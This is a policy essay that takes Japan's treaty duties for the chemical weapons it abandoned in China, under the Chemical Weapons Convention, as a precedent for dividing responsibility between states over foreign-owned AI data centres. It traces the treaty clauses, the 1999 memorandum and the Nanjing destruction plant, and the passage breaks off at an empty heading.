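# Japan's abandoned chemical weapons in China as a precedent for dividing duties over foreign-owned compute

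## Chemical weapons left in China and computers owned from abroad

As the Second World War ended, the Imperial Japanese Army abandoned chemical weapons in China, burying shells, toxic smoke canisters and gas cylinders or dumping them in water. Since 1997, Japan has had a treaty duty to pay for and carry out their destruction, and China has had a duty to cooperate. A similar question could arise with artificial intelligence, because a firm from one country can own computers in another that train and run powerful AI systems. Governments that agreed to limit or inspect such systems would have to settle what each of the two states owed. Japan and China have nearly thirty years of experience with one way of dividing such duties.

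### What the Japanese army left behind

Japanese forces used poison gas in China during the war, but estimates of how often differ widely. The *Position Paper on the Chemical Weapons Abandoned by Japan in China* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 1,241 documented uses and more than 200,000 military and civilian casualties. The *China Chemical Overview* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, repeats older estimates of roughly 2,000 attacks between 1937 and 1945 and over 80,000 casualties. The two sets of figures are very unlikely to rest on the same records, since the Chinese paper gives fewer attacks but more than twice the casualties. The Chinese figures come from a party to the dispute, in a paper written to press Japan at a treaty conference.

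The Chinese ministry says the Japanese army buried the weapons or dumped them in rivers and lakes on the eve of defeat in 1945 to cover up its crimes. *Development of the ACW projects*, an undated page from Japan's Cabinet Office, which runs the Japanese programme, describes the weapons only as "left over in China" at the end of the war and gives no motive. A case in Japan offers some support for the claim of deliberate dumping. In 1995 a former member of the Japanese military testified that, just after the surrender, he had thrown chemical weapons into Lake Kussharo, on the northern island of Hokkaido, on a superior's orders. A survey of the lake bed later that year found objects that looked like chemical weapons. *化学・生物兵器の軍縮・不拡散に向けた取り組み*, a 2002 review by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs of its work on chemical and biological disarmament, records the testimony.

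By 2023 China had counted more than 120 locations in 18 provinces, autonomous regions and municipalities where abandoned chemical weapons had been found. OPCW (2019), from the international body that oversees their destruction, had put the number at over 90. The two figures need not conflict, since searchers keep finding new sites. The Cabinet Office estimates that most of the weapons lie at Haerbaling, in the north-eastern province of Jilin, but there are many smaller sites where troops happened to keep their stores. At Mudanjiang, in neighbouring Heilongjiang, Chinese investigators found that the Japanese army had built half-buried ammunition depots and stationed a tank battalion in a nearby village. Joint Chinese and Japanese teams have been there more than ten times and have recovered over 20,000 chemical munitions, according to *Japanese delegation shocked by hazards of chemical weapons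 left by invading army*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Those make up 97 percent of all the wartime munitions dug up in the area.

After eighty years underground, the weapons are harder to handle. The Cabinet Office describes corroded or misshapen munitions, some of them leaking, that pose a risk from both the explosive charge and the chemical inside. Even trained workers in planned operations get hurt. Anadolu's *Japanese nationals injured during disposal of abandoned chemical weapons in China* (2026) reports that shells ruptured during work in Jilin on 26 May 2026 and contaminated the arms of two Japanese workers. Japan's chief cabinet secretary said their injuries were not life-threatening. People who find a shell by chance have no such preparation. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the weapons have caused more than 2,000 casualties since the war, a total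 it calls incomplete, and that leaking agents have seriously polluted soil and water. It also says Japan has never supplied full and accurate information on the burial sites, so many weapons are found unexpectedly and China has to treat each find as an emergency.

### The Convention and the two states

China first raised the issue of the abandoned weapons in 1987, at the disarmament conference in Geneva where governments were negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, and in 1990 it asked Japan directly to deal with them. The Geneva talks produced the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, entered into force on 29 April 1997 and had 193 member states by July 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). Japan ratified it in September 1995, and China did so four days before it took effect.

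Under OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, members promise never to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any that they have or that they abandoned on another member's territory. The treaty defines abandoned chemical weapons as those that a state left on another state's territory after 1 January 1925 without the other state's consent. Abandoned weapons can also count as old chemical weapons, a category that covers weapons made before 1925 and those made between 1925 and 1946 that have decayed too far to be used as weapons.

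In 1996 Japan raised 26 munitions from Lake Kussharo. It declared them as old chemical weapons the next year, and in autumn 2000 it began destroying them in a plant built near where they were stored. Inspectors confirmed that none remained. The Japanese army had left these weapons on Japan's own territory, so nobody had to ask who should pay or who could enter. Both questions arise for the weapons the same army left in China, because they are on another state's territory.

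The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, administers the treaty. All members meet in a conference once a year, but two smaller bodies handle most of the work on abandoned weapons. The Executive Council, made up of 41 member states elected for two-year terms, approves destruction plans and changes to deadlines. It can ask a state that fails to meet its obligations to correct the problem within a set time, and in grave and urgent cases it takes the matter to the United Nations. The Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff that includes the inspectors, checks states' declarations and, where there is doubt, establishes which state left the weapons behind.

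Under the treaty, Japan is the "Abandoning State Party" and China the "Territorial State Party". These terms fit only abandoned weapons, so broader ones are used here for both weapons and computers. The home state is the one whose government or firm owns the item or left it behind, and the host state is the one where the item is located.

The common summary of the arrangement, that the home state pays and the host only receives inspectors, is roughly right about Japan but leaves out most of what China does. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* obliges the abandoning state to provide "all necessary financial, technical, expert, facility as well as other resources", while the territorial state owes "appropriate cooperation", a phrase the annex does not define.

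China must declare the abandoned chemical weapons on its land. A territorial state must report what it knows when it joins the treaty, and each later discovery within 180 days. The abandoning state makes its own declaration, and the OPCW's instructions for filling in these reports (2008) treat the two separately. China had submitted 59 declarations by April 2023, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023).

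China also decides whether and on what terms the work may happen. In the memorandum the two governments signed on 30 July 1999, Japan undertook to obey Chinese law, and on that basis China consented to destruction inside its borders. According to the Japanese announcement, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps online as *Signing of the Memorandum of Understanding between Japan and China* (1999), the operation would in principle follow Chinese environmental standards. The two governments would choose the sites together, and experts from both sides would examine the technology before any decision. The treaty had left such matters open, and the German research institute BICC observed in 1997, the year the treaty took effect, that its annexes left many details unaddressed.

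The host also does a good deal of the physical work. China says its experts have joined hundreds of excavations, and that in 2023 it was storing 32,300 recovered items at Japan's request until Japan could destroy them. By then it had received 146 inspections of the Japanese weapons. The host does let inspectors in, as the formula provides, but this is one of its many tasks.

The host also does not have to wait for the home state to act. It has a right to call the abandoning state into consultations, which must begin within 30 days of the Technical Secretariat learning of the request. The annex lets the territorial state, alone or together with the abandoning state, ask the Executive Council to change the timetable if necessary; that provision does not mention a request from the abandoning state alone. China (2026) also used the Executive Council's March meeting to ask for stronger monitoring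 of the destruction. From 31 August to 5 September, the OPCW's Director-General and a delegation from the Council toured sites in Jilin at China's invitation, the seventh such visit according to Global Times' *OPCW's visit to China offers an objective view*. In November, Chinese diplomats held an event in The Hague about Japan's delays, which drew more than 100 representatives from over 40 countries, according to *Roundup* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

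These powers make it harder to apportion blame later. Japan cannot dig or build without China's agreement, so a slow year may reflect too little Japanese money, a late Chinese permit, or a technical problem that neither side could have solved faster. The formula obscures this by implying that the host only grants access and so could hardly cause delay.

### Compute

Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems, and the data centres that house them. Training adjusts a system's internal numbers to fit a vast body of examples, and for the largest systems it occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished system for its users also takes chips, and a popular system may need a great many. Data centres need a lot of electricity and cooling. Proposals for controlling AI often begin with the hardware because a data centre stays where it is and inspectors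 can visit it, whereas software can cross a border in seconds. Several parties may have a stake in one data centre. One firm owns it, the land and the power grid belong to the host state, and the user may be a tenant, a customer that rents compute there. The tenant may come from a third country and never visit. The owner may know how much compute the tenant buys but very little about what it is for.

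### Who answers for a foreign-owned data centre

No treaty currently caps the size of AI systems or sends inspectors into data centres. A future treaty might forbid training above a certain size, or require that inspectors be able to check what the chips are doing. If a firm from one country owned a large data centre in another, some state would have to make sure the firm complied, pay for the checks and explain itself if something went wrong.

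The Chemical Weapons Convention's general rules for people and firms come close to putting every duty on the host state. Each member must forbid banned activity by any person or company on its territory. It must also extend its criminal law to its own nationals abroad, but that duty covers only natural persons, not companies. Under a similar rule for compute, a firm's data centre abroad would be mainly the host's concern, and the home state would owe little beyond prosecuting its own citizens. The host might then have to police machines whose operators, records and remote controls are all in another country. If the home state had the whole job instead, it could put pressure on the firm's headquarters, but its officials would have no right to enter a building on foreign soil. The rule for abandoned weapons divides the job between the two states.

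The cases differ in three important ways. China never agreed to take the weapons, and the treaty's definition of abandoned chemical weapons depends on that lack of consent, whereas a host state normally licenses a data centre and often competes to attract it. The weapons belonged to an army, while a data centre usually belongs to a private company with its own interests. Japan's duty ends when the last weapon is gone, but supervision of a data centre would have to continue for as long as it runs. Only two claims based on the arrangement might carry over to data centres.

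The first claim is that an owner's home state can owe money, expertise and results for something in a place where it has no authority, while the host state can control access without taking over the cost. China and Japan seem to accept this principle, though they argue about whether Japan is doing enough. The Chinese position paper quotes the annex's sentences on resources and cooperation as the legal basis for the work, and *Abandoned Chemical Weapons (ACW) projects in China*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, reproduces them as a statement of Japan's obligation.

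The record gives much weaker support to the second claim, that such a division gets the work done. In *Statement at the One Hundred and Eleventh Session of the Executive Council*, Michii (2026), Japan's ambassador to the OPCW, reported that Japan had destroyed 149,378 of 183,133 declared items, or about 82 percent, by the end of February 2026. But declared items are only those already found, and according to Xinhua, Japan has missed four deadlines and may miss a fifth in 2027.

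The two governments explain the delay differently. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs blames "insufficient attention and inputs", and Xinhua adds that Japan cut its budget for the work by 22 percent in 2026. Japan's Cabinet Office blames the state of the weapons, and says that even European countries have little experience of quickly destroying munitions that have been buried for decades. What the precedent shows about dividing duties depends on which explanation is closer to the truth. If corroded shells caused the delay, a single state holding all the duties would also have been slow, so the division is not to blame. If the cause was too little money and attention, the division may be at fault, because the state that pays is not the one whose people live near the shells. Lake Kussharo, with 26 munitions and one government, is too small a case to show which explanation is right.

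## How the Chemical Weapons Convention divides the duties

The rule that Japan pays and China cooperates comes from one short paragraph in an annex to the Convention, while Article I requires both states to destroy the weapons. How these provisions fit together would matter a great deal if Japan stopped paying, or if nobody could show who had left a particular shell.

### Two duties to destroy the same shell

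Article I, paragraph 2 requires each member to destroy the chemical weapons that it owns or possesses, or that are located anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. A shell that Japan abandoned in Jilin is on Chinese territory, so China has a duty to destroy it, regardless of who made it. Paragraph 3 requires each member to destroy all the chemical weapons it abandoned on another member's territory, so Japan also has a duty to destroy that shell.

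The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production* describes this as a "joint and severable obligation". Lawyers more often write "joint and several", which means that each debtor owes the whole debt. On this reading, neither state can use the other's actions or refusals as an excuse. The annex gives Japan the greater share of the work but does not release China, so if Japan stopped, it would be in breach and China would still have to get rid of the shells.

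That is one government's reading, and the wording allows another. Paragraph 3 covers "all chemical weapons" that a state abandoned, while paragraph 2 covers only "chemical weapons". The difference is deliberate, and the chairman of the negotiations wrote in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) that it was a precondition of the compromise on who should destroy abandoned weapons. A host state could therefore argue that paragraph 2 does not give it a full duty to destroy weapons that another state left. The American commentary does not give the missing "all" this meaning.

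Paragraph 2 also reflects a disagreement about companies. According to the U.S. government, the negotiators could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent developed by a company that it partly owns but that is located in another member state. They avoided the question by applying jurisdiction and control to places, where the law is clearer, and ownership and possession to the weapons themselves. A host state is therefore responsible for all chemical weapons in its territory. A home state is responsible abroad only for weapons that the state itself owns or possesses, or that are in a place it controls, such as a military base.

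Paragraph 3 is different because the duty it creates depends on neither ownership nor control. Japan has controlled nothing in Jilin since 1945, but it must destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned there. The duty covers only weapons left on the territory of another member. A state that abandoned weapons in a country outside the treaty must declare them but generally need not destroy them. If China had not joined, the Convention would have required little more of Japan than a declaration.

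### Consent and the year 1925

Under Article II, paragraph 6, the special rules apply only to chemical weapons abandoned after 1 January 1925 without the host's consent. The year comes from the Geneva Protocol, the ban on using poison gas in war that governments signed in June 1925. The U.S. government gives this explanation in its comments on old chemical weapons, a category defined using the same year, and adds that 1925 roughly marks the end of production of First World War types. The cutoff date covers all of Japan's war in China but excludes the gas shells of 1914 to 1918, unless someone abandoned them later.

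The consent test separates abandoned weapons from stocks that one state keeps in another by agreement. Article IV, paragraph 11, covers those stocks and places a much heavier burden on the host. The host must make "the fullest efforts" to have the weapons removed within a year of joining the treaty. If that fails, it may ask the OPCW and other members for help, but it must still destroy whatever remains. If the owner is also a member, it shares the responsibility, but no clause like paragraph 15 of the annex obliges it to provide all the resources. A host that agreed to the weapons therefore doesn't get the favourable division that China has. Host states usually agree to data centres, so their position is closer to that host's than to China's.

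The definition fits badly where a Japanese unit surrendered its chemical weapons. If the army that received them later buried them, Japan could argue that it had not abandoned them or, if that army was Chinese, that China had consented. A handover to Soviet forces would support only the first argument, because the consent must come from the state where the weapons lie.

The Japanese army's known conduct in 1945 mostly weakens such an argument. Deng and Evans (1997), in *Social and Environmental Aspects of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China*, write that the army hid its stockpiles because Tokyo feared the Soviet army would find them and learn that Japan had violated the Geneva Protocol. On 12 August 1945, the Japanese army's Unit 516 threw drums of chemical agent from a railway bridge into the Nenjiang River. Another unit buried more than 200 drums in two pits. Deng and Evans also write that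 Chinese forces found no chemical weapons when they retook occupied territory. That is a sweeping claim about a very large area, and even if the army hid weapons at some depots, it may have surrendered them at others.

Members' declarations are unlikely to settle the matter, because the treaty requires states to report transfers and receipts of chemical weapons only from 1 January 1946, and a handover in the autumn of 1945 would fall just before that date. If Japan won the argument over a particular cache, Article I, paragraph 2, would leave China responsible for it.

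Articles III and IV also let China exempt weapons buried on its territory before 1977. The U.S. government explains the exemption as a way to spare states dangerous and expensive work on weapons that pose little risk to the treaty's purpose. Since a state can exempt only weapons on its own territory, Japan could hardly use the exemption to leave shells in Chinese soil. The exemption ends once someone digs a weapon up, as happens on Chinese building sites and river beds.

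### Declaring the weapons and proving whose they are

Paragraphs 8 and 10 of the annex required China and Japan each to report what it knew about the weapons within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for that country. Each report had to cover the location, type, quantity and condition of the weapons, as far as possible, and how they came to be abandoned. Both countries filed their reports in May 1997, after several years of joint visits to the sites, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

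The two reports draw on different knowledge. *Destruction of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China* (Evans 1997), a paper for the research institute BICC, reproduces experts' lists of the details each side should report. The abandoning state should give the date and manner of abandonment, the chemical in each munition and the year of production. The territorial state should give the date of discovery and the condition of the weapons, and name the abandoning state, noting whether it is known or only presumed. If both reports were complete, the OPCW could check one against the other.

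In practice Japan had little to put in its list. Evans notes that the Japanese military burned documents before the surrender, so that in 1997 the most authoritative information came from Chinese discoveries. The joint surveys had mostly re-examined weapons that China had already found. Japan therefore had the duty to destroy the weapons but depended on China to tell it where they were. China saw Japan's lack of information as a failing, and had complained in Geneva in 1992 that the foreign state concerned had supplied no information at all.

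Paragraph 9 sets a 180-day deadline for later finds, covering any member that discovers abandoned weapons. The OPCW's declaration instructions, *Abandoned Chemical Weapons* (2008), apply it to both the abandoning state and the state where the weapons lie. They go further than the treaty's wording by including an abandoning state that discovers *information* about such weapons in another country. A file found in a Tokyo archive could therefore start the 180 days, as a shell found in a Chinese field does.

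The deadline is still awkward for field teams. Evans asked in 1997 what a recovery team should do if it found another twenty munitions after the inspectors had checked everything declared. Waiting for a new inspection could be impractical, but moving or destroying the munitions could remove clues to their age and origin. Experts had discussed reporting all the old weapons found in a 180-day period together, but they had reached no such understanding for abandoned weapons.

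Declarations may also conflict, or the accused state may deny that the weapons are its own. Paragraph 11 requires the Technical Secretariat to check the information on site and, if necessary, to verify where the weapons came from and gather evidence on which state abandoned them. Its report goes to the Executive Council, the territorial state and the state that the territorial state or the Secretariat has named. Under paragraph 12, either state can contest the report, including by taking the matter to the Council.

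This power matters because Japan did not accept responsibility at first. Deng and Evans report that before the joint surveys Japan said it could not take on the destruction, for lack of evidence about who owned the weapons. It also claimed to have sent only incapacitating agents, such as tear gas, to China. A 1991 survey at Shijiazhuang, in Hebei province, confirmed only six of 50 shells as Japanese. But by 1997 the surveys had led Tokyo to recognise that most of the abandoned munitions had belonged to its army, and that they included lethal agents such as mustard and lewisite. The Secretariat did not have to impose the finding. By March 2002, the OPCW had sent nine inspections to check the two countries' declarations.

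### The plan, the money and the deadlines

Once it is clear who abandoned the weapons, China has the right to request consultations with Japan, and it must inform the Technical Secretariat of the request at once. Under paragraph 14, talks must open within 30 days of that notice, and the two states must send the Secretariat an agreed plan for destruction within 180 days of it. The Council can extend the deadline for the plan, but only if both states ask. The annex sets no deadline for China's request and has no fallback plan if the talks fail.

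Paragraph 15 requires Japan to provide "all necessary" resources and China to provide "appropriate cooperation". The word "necessary" ties Japan's duty to the result, so Japan cannot use an inadequate budget as a defence. But the treaty sets no method for deciding what is necessary in a given year, and Japan draws up its own budget.

China's duty to provide "appropriate cooperation" is even vaguer. Evans thought the phrase could mean sharing costs directly, supplying staff or equipment, or lending infrastructure free of charge, and that a reader could infer all of these or none. The U.S. government reads it narrowly, so that the territorial state is responsible only for cooperating and the abandoning state provides all the financial and technical assistance. This reading fits the text better, because if China had to share the costs, it would be supplying part of what Japan must supply in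 full. But neither reading settles whether China may charge for land, labour or storage, or how quickly it must issue permits.

The paragraph also does not settle where the destruction takes place. Evans reports that some Chinese authorities wanted to ship the weapons to Japan, but the Japanese thought moving them was too dangerous. The two governments confirmed only in December 1996 that the work would happen in China. Article IV requires each state to follow its national safety standards when it destroys weapons, but here one state destroys weapons on another's territory, which leaves unclear whose standards apply. The 1999 memorandum settled on Chinese standards, at least in principle.

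Paragraph 17 applies the ordinary deadlines for destroying chemical weapons. Destruction had to begin within two years of the treaty taking effect and finish within ten, which meant April 2007. Munitions filled with less dangerous chemicals had to be destroyed within five years. These deadlines suit a state with a known stockpile in guarded bunkers, but not weapons that builders and farmers are still finding. Evans pointed out in 1997 that the treaty gave no clear directions for Japanese weapons that China might discover twenty years later. He thought its spirit implied that Japan's duty would continue.

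The Executive Council can relax the rules on destruction, and has more freedom to do so if the abandoned weapons also count as old. Japan's wartime munitions count as old if they have decayed beyond use, so a finding that they have done so favours Japan. For old weapons, the Council may modify the rules or, in exceptional cases, suspend them. For weapons that are still usable, it may change only the time limit and the order of destruction, and only in exceptional circumstances. In both cases, it must first find that the change poses no risk to the treaty's purpose, and the request must contain specific proposals and detailed reasons.

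But Japan cannot make this request by itself. Several other steps in the annex also depend on which state takes them.

| Step | Who may take it | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Contest the Secretariat's report on the weapons and their origin | Either state | 12 |
| Call for consultations on destruction | Territorial state | 13 |
| Ask for more time to submit the joint plan | Both states together | 14 |
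| Ask for help when the abandoning state is unknown or not a member | Territorial state | 16 |
| Ask the Council to relax the rules on destruction | Territorial state, alone or with the abandoning state | 17 |
| Ask the Council to put a bilateral agreement ahead of the annex | Territorial state, alone or with the abandoning state | 18 |

An ordinary possessor of chemical weapons that is running late can apply for its own extension, as can a state that finds old weapons on its land. Under paragraph 17, Japan needs China's support for an extension. Japan might argue that it can also use the ordinary procedure, because the paragraph applies the general rules to abandoned weapons, but the paragraph makes those rules "subject to" the special ones.

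China's hold over the timetable is limited, though. If China refused to support an extension, Japan would miss its deadline and the weapons would remain on Chinese soil. On the American reading of Article I, China would then also be in breach, because it too owes their destruction. China can therefore bargain over the terms of an extension more easily than it can refuse one.

Under paragraph 18, the two states may make their own agreement, and the Council may decide that parts of it override the annex if the agreement still ensures destruction. Japan cannot ask for that decision alone either, so the host has influence over the rules.

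Under paragraph 16, if nobody can identify the state that abandoned the weapons, or if that state has not joined the treaty, the territorial state may ask the OPCW and other members for assistance, but they have no stated duty to agree. The territorial state therefore bears the initial cost of an unsolved case, which gives China a strong reason to preserve evidence and an accused state some reason to dispute it.

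### Who pays for inspections and who receives them

Under Article IV, paragraph 16, each state pays to destroy the weapons it is obliged to destroy and to verify their storage and destruction, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise. That rule is simple for a state with its own stockpile, but China and Japan are both obliged to destroy the same weapons, and the paragraph gives no way to choose between them. The question was still open when the treaty took effect. Evans's September 1997 overview of the costs listed China, Japan and the OPCW as possible payers for inspections. For ordinary stockpiles, the OPCW paid for inspectors' travel as far as the border and the host state paid from there. Evans suggested that Japan might pay the host's share for weapons in China.

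The member states settled most of this two years later in the OPCW's *Costs of Inspections of Abandoned Chemical Weapons* (1999), a decision dated 29 June 1999 that took effect from the start of that year. For abandoned weapons that are not old, the abandoning state pays for all verification, including the first inspection. For those that the Secretariat has confirmed as old, the OPCW pays for the first inspection and any others needed to check the declarations, and the abandoning state pays for all later verification.

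The territorial state pays no share in either case, though as a member it contributes to the OPCW's general budget, as Japan does. Evans records that for the first part of 1996 the OPCW's preparatory body assessed Japan at about 3.77 million Dutch guilders and China at about 180,000. Japan therefore pays far more than China even for the inspections that the OPCW funds.

Which state counts as the inspected state is less clear. Article IV requires each member to give inspectors access to any destruction plant that it owns or possesses, or that stands in a place under its jurisdiction. A Japanese plant on Chinese soil fits both descriptions, so both states have a claim to the role. The solution was to make them act together. In June 2010 the Executive Council approved the OPCW's *Arrangement for the Destruction at the Abandoned Chemical Weapons Mobile Destruction Facility* (2010), which the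 Secretariat had negotiated with both governments for movable equipment that would start work in Nanjing.

Under the arrangement, China and Japan set up a single point of contact with representatives of both. The two states brief the inspectors together on arrival and must produce requested records within 24 hours. Inspectors may interview anyone who works at the plant, with representatives of both states present. Either state can object to a question. The chief inspector can then explain the question's relevance and submit it in writing, and if the objection stands, the team may record the refusal in its findings. The inspectors may not operate the plant, so they ask the point of contact to have specific operations carried out.

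China alone issues the inspectors' badges, assigns their radio frequencies, and supplies the national safety and environmental rules that they must follow. Joint responsibility stops either government from sending inspectors away to ask the other, but each can object to a question separately, so inspectors have to satisfy both. The Council added that the arrangement set no precedent for later agreements.

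### How the negotiators reached the compromise

When China raised the matter in Geneva in 1987, the draft treaty did not yet make the abandoning state responsible. Sources differ slightly on when Japan began to engage. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dates the joint site visits from 1990, the year China asked Japan to act. Deng and Evans date the bilateral talks from 1991, when both governments realised that the treaty would put the burden on the abandoning state. Japan was only an observer in the first two surveys, in 1991 and 1992.

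China proposed on 20 February 1992, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Proposals on the Issue of Abandoned Chemical Weapons* (1992), that the state that used and abandoned the weapons should destroy them and undo the consequences. It argued that putting this burden on the victim would be unjust and would encourage states with chemical weapons to use them abroad and leave them behind. China therefore wanted the rule to cover weapons abandoned "in the past or in the future", without a starting date. It also wanted an exception to each state's general duty to destroy the chemical weapons under its control, so that the abandoning state alone would be responsible.

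A week later the two delegations argued the point in public, as the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the 614th Plenary Meeting* (1992) shows. China's delegate, Hu Xiaodi, said that about 2.3 million munitions had been found and that China had destroyed or partly treated about 300,000 of them. He admitted that most were still buried and that nobody could verify the figure without digging. He called the attribution of responsibility the key to the issue. But he offered some flexibility, since the Chinese wording let the states concerned "seek proper solutions through consultations among themselves".

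According to the Conference on Disarmament's record, Japan's ambassador, Donowaki, replied that the conference was not the place for bilateral disputes. He then gave several reasons against a general rule. A state has sovereignty over its territory, so weapons found there should be its "primary concern", though he did not insist on calling this a responsibility. An abandoning state normally has no right to enter the country where the weapons lie. It may also be hard to identify or may not join the treaty, in which case nobody would destroy the weapons. Making states responsible retroactively, for an unknown number of years, would cause confusion. He was open to a cut-off date, and he welcomed China's proposal for international help where nobody could identify the abandoning state. He also accepted that the treaty should provide for cooperation where that state was known and the host wanted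 its help.

The final text resolves most of these objections while keeping China's principle. Japan must pay and do the work, but it can enter China only under a plan both countries have agreed to. The Technical Secretariat can establish who abandoned the weapons. Responsibility goes back only to 1925, but the entire war with Japan came later, so the limit does not exclude the weapons China cared about most.

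China did not get everything it asked for. It had proposed that the OPCW *shall* help a host when the abandoning state is unknown or outside the treaty, but paragraph 16 only lets the host ask for help. Article I does not include the exception China wanted to the host's own duty, and the treaty sets no timetable for weapons found later. China had wanted abandoned weapons that were already known about destroyed within five years of the treaty taking effect, and any others within two years of discovery. That second limit would have supplied the rule that Evans found missing in 1997, though the record since then suggests that Japan would have struggled to meet it.

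The agreement on abandoned weapons was still provisional in June 1992. A Conference on Disarmament note by the chairman, the German ambassador Adolf Ritter von Wagner, lists it as *ad referendum*, meaning that delegations had accepted it subject to their governments' approval. The note explained von Wagner's compromise draft of the whole treaty. By August the American negotiator was urging all 39 countries in the talks to accept that draft. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that there would be no further revisions. A government that disliked the terms on abandoned weapons could therefore only reject the entire draft.

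## Nanjing: the 1999 memorandum and the first destruction plant

The first plant for destroying Japan's abandoned weapons in China started work at Nanjing in October 2010, more than eleven years after the two governments signed the memorandum that governs the work. The Convention had left them to decide who would dig up, guard and transport the weapons and who would build the facilities, and Nanjing was the first full test of the division of duties they agreed on.

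### The terms of 1999

According to the Japanese announcement kept by FAS, the memorandum responded to China's wish to confirm the framework for destroying the weapons. Japan's ambassador, Sakutaro Tanino, signed it in Beijing with Wang Yi, then an assistant foreign minister.

The memorandum repeats the annex's sentence on resources and cooperation. It also covers shells found decades later, a gap Evans had noticed. Japan accepted responsibility for weapons confirmed as its former army's and for any confirmed in future. The two sides examine a shell together to confirm its origin, so Japan's experts have a say in what Japan must destroy. If a shell's origin is in doubt, the Technical Secretariat can still investigate.

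China's consent rests on Japan's promise to obey Chinese law, so China could argue that a serious breach removed the basis for that consent. The clause containing the promise also commits Japan to give the highest priority to preventing pollution and keeping workers safe.

The two governments jointly decide the objectives, rules, time limit, sites and technology of the destruction. The technology must be "mature" and fully reliable. Chinese environmental standards apply in principle, but in April 2003 the experts were still discussing the standards after agreeing on the technology, according to a statement by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Because the decisions are joint, each government has a veto, and the announced terms include no procedure for breaking a deadlock.

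The two governments describe the time limit differently. In July 2026, on the memorandum's 27th anniversary, the Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning said that the Convention and the memorandum had required Japan to finish by 2007 (Global Times, *FM urges Japan to fully eliminate hazards of abandoned chemical weapons*). According to Japan's 1999 announcement, the governments had not yet decided the time limit but would base it on the Convention.

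### The offices and the meetings

Japan's Cabinet adopted its policy on the weapons in March 1999, and the Abandoned Chemical Weapons Office opened on 1 April in what is now the Cabinet Office. According to the Cabinet Office, the weapons office exists to meet Japan's treaty duty and promote good relations with China. China set up a counterpart office in its Foreign Ministry.

The two sides meet in the Japan–China Joint Working Group, set up in 1997 and made up of officials at division-head level. In 1999 they added a meeting of experts under it, which dealt with technical and practical questions about once a month. By 2013 the working group met once a year to review past work and plan ahead. Japan and China also met the Technical Secretariat twice a year, according to Japan (2013), a paper for a review conference of the Convention.

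These bodies connect officials in Tokyo and Beijing, but the weapons lie in provinces where local governments and military districts also have a say. Japan wrote in 2013 that it mostly depended on the Chinese government to deal with these local authorities. If a local office held up a permit, Japanese officials could do little except ask their counterparts in Beijing for help.

### One shell from discovery to destruction

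When a builder in southern China turns up a corroded shell, the Chinese authorities have to deal with the emergency. Japan has given China posters and leaflets to help residents and officials recognise the danger, but its main contribution at this stage is information. Japan's *Report on the Current Status of the ACW Project in China* (2024) lists what the government has handed over: burial locations, the positions of troops and depots at the end of the war, the materials used to make the weapons, and testimony from former soldiers. It adds that such information is getting harder to find. A destruction plan published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs commits Japan to keep collecting it and to pass it on promptly. China considers this inadequate, and Mao asked in July 2026 for "actionable intelligence".

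In March 2013 Japan commissioned the Chinese side to excavate a site in Guangzhou where more shells might be buried. The diggers reported eight suspected chemical weapons, which the two countries planned to examine together, according to Japan's *Report on the Current Status of the ACW Projects in China* (2013). Neither country could settle alone whether the finds were Japanese.

Larger excavations need a longer plan that both governments accept. Since 2023 they had been negotiating one for three places, including Jiamusi and Hunchun in the north-east, but they had not reached agreement by September 2024. Japan told the OPCW that it could not accept sole blame for this, because the plan needed mutual consent. Teams were nonetheless digging at Jiamusi in summer 2024.

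After the shell is dug up, experts separate it from the ordinary ammunition often buried with it. They examine, pack and seal it, then send it to a temporary storehouse guarded by the Chinese side. Both governments declare it to the OPCW, normally within 180 days of its discovery. The shell may then stay in storage for years. Shells recovered in the first joint excavation, in September 2000 at Beian in the north-east, could not be destroyed for at least ten years because there was no destruction plant before the one at Nanjing.

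To prepare a plant, Japan manages the project, sets the requirements for the site and buys the destruction equipment. China has the site designed and built, obtains the explosives, guards the site, and transports the shells when the plant is ready. In practice these duties overlap. At Shijiazhuang, Chinese companies drew up the designs at Japan's request, and the two governments then discussed them for longer than they had expected.

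The plant is mobile. According to *Destruction Operation by Mobile Destruction Facilities*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, it consists of container-sized units that fit on trailers, so crews can take it apart and set it up again near another storehouse. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe announced the idea of mobile plants to China's premier, Wen Jiabao, in April 2007, the month of the Convention's original deadline, as a way to speed up the work. One plant was to serve the south and another the north.

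Japan operates the equipment. The Executive Council's 2010 plan for verifying the work allows two kinds of technology. A detonation chamber uses an explosive charge to break the shell open inside a closed vessel, where heat destroys the chemical. A static kiln heats the shell until its explosive goes off and its contents burn. Both treat the gases before releasing them. Several of the agents contain arsenic, so a plant must capture the arsenic compounds that remain. The experts test difficult material before choosing a method, as they did in April 2024 with samples of a mixture stored at Liaoyuan.

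Japan pays for each of these steps except the inspections that the OPCW funds for old weapons, but both governments can stop the work. China can withhold a permit, a truck, the explosives or the site, and Japan can withhold money or switch off its own equipment. Work can also stop for safety reasons. During the Nanjing operation, the plant's chimney appeared to be releasing more dioxin, a toxic by-product of burning, than the reference level allowed, and work stopped for about five months while the two sides looked for the cause. Japan's account does not identify which government called the halt.

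This division also affects who gets hurt. Anadolu reported that the two workers injured in Jilin in May 2026 were Japanese, and that the Chinese side gave them first aid and took them to hospital.

### What the inspectors see

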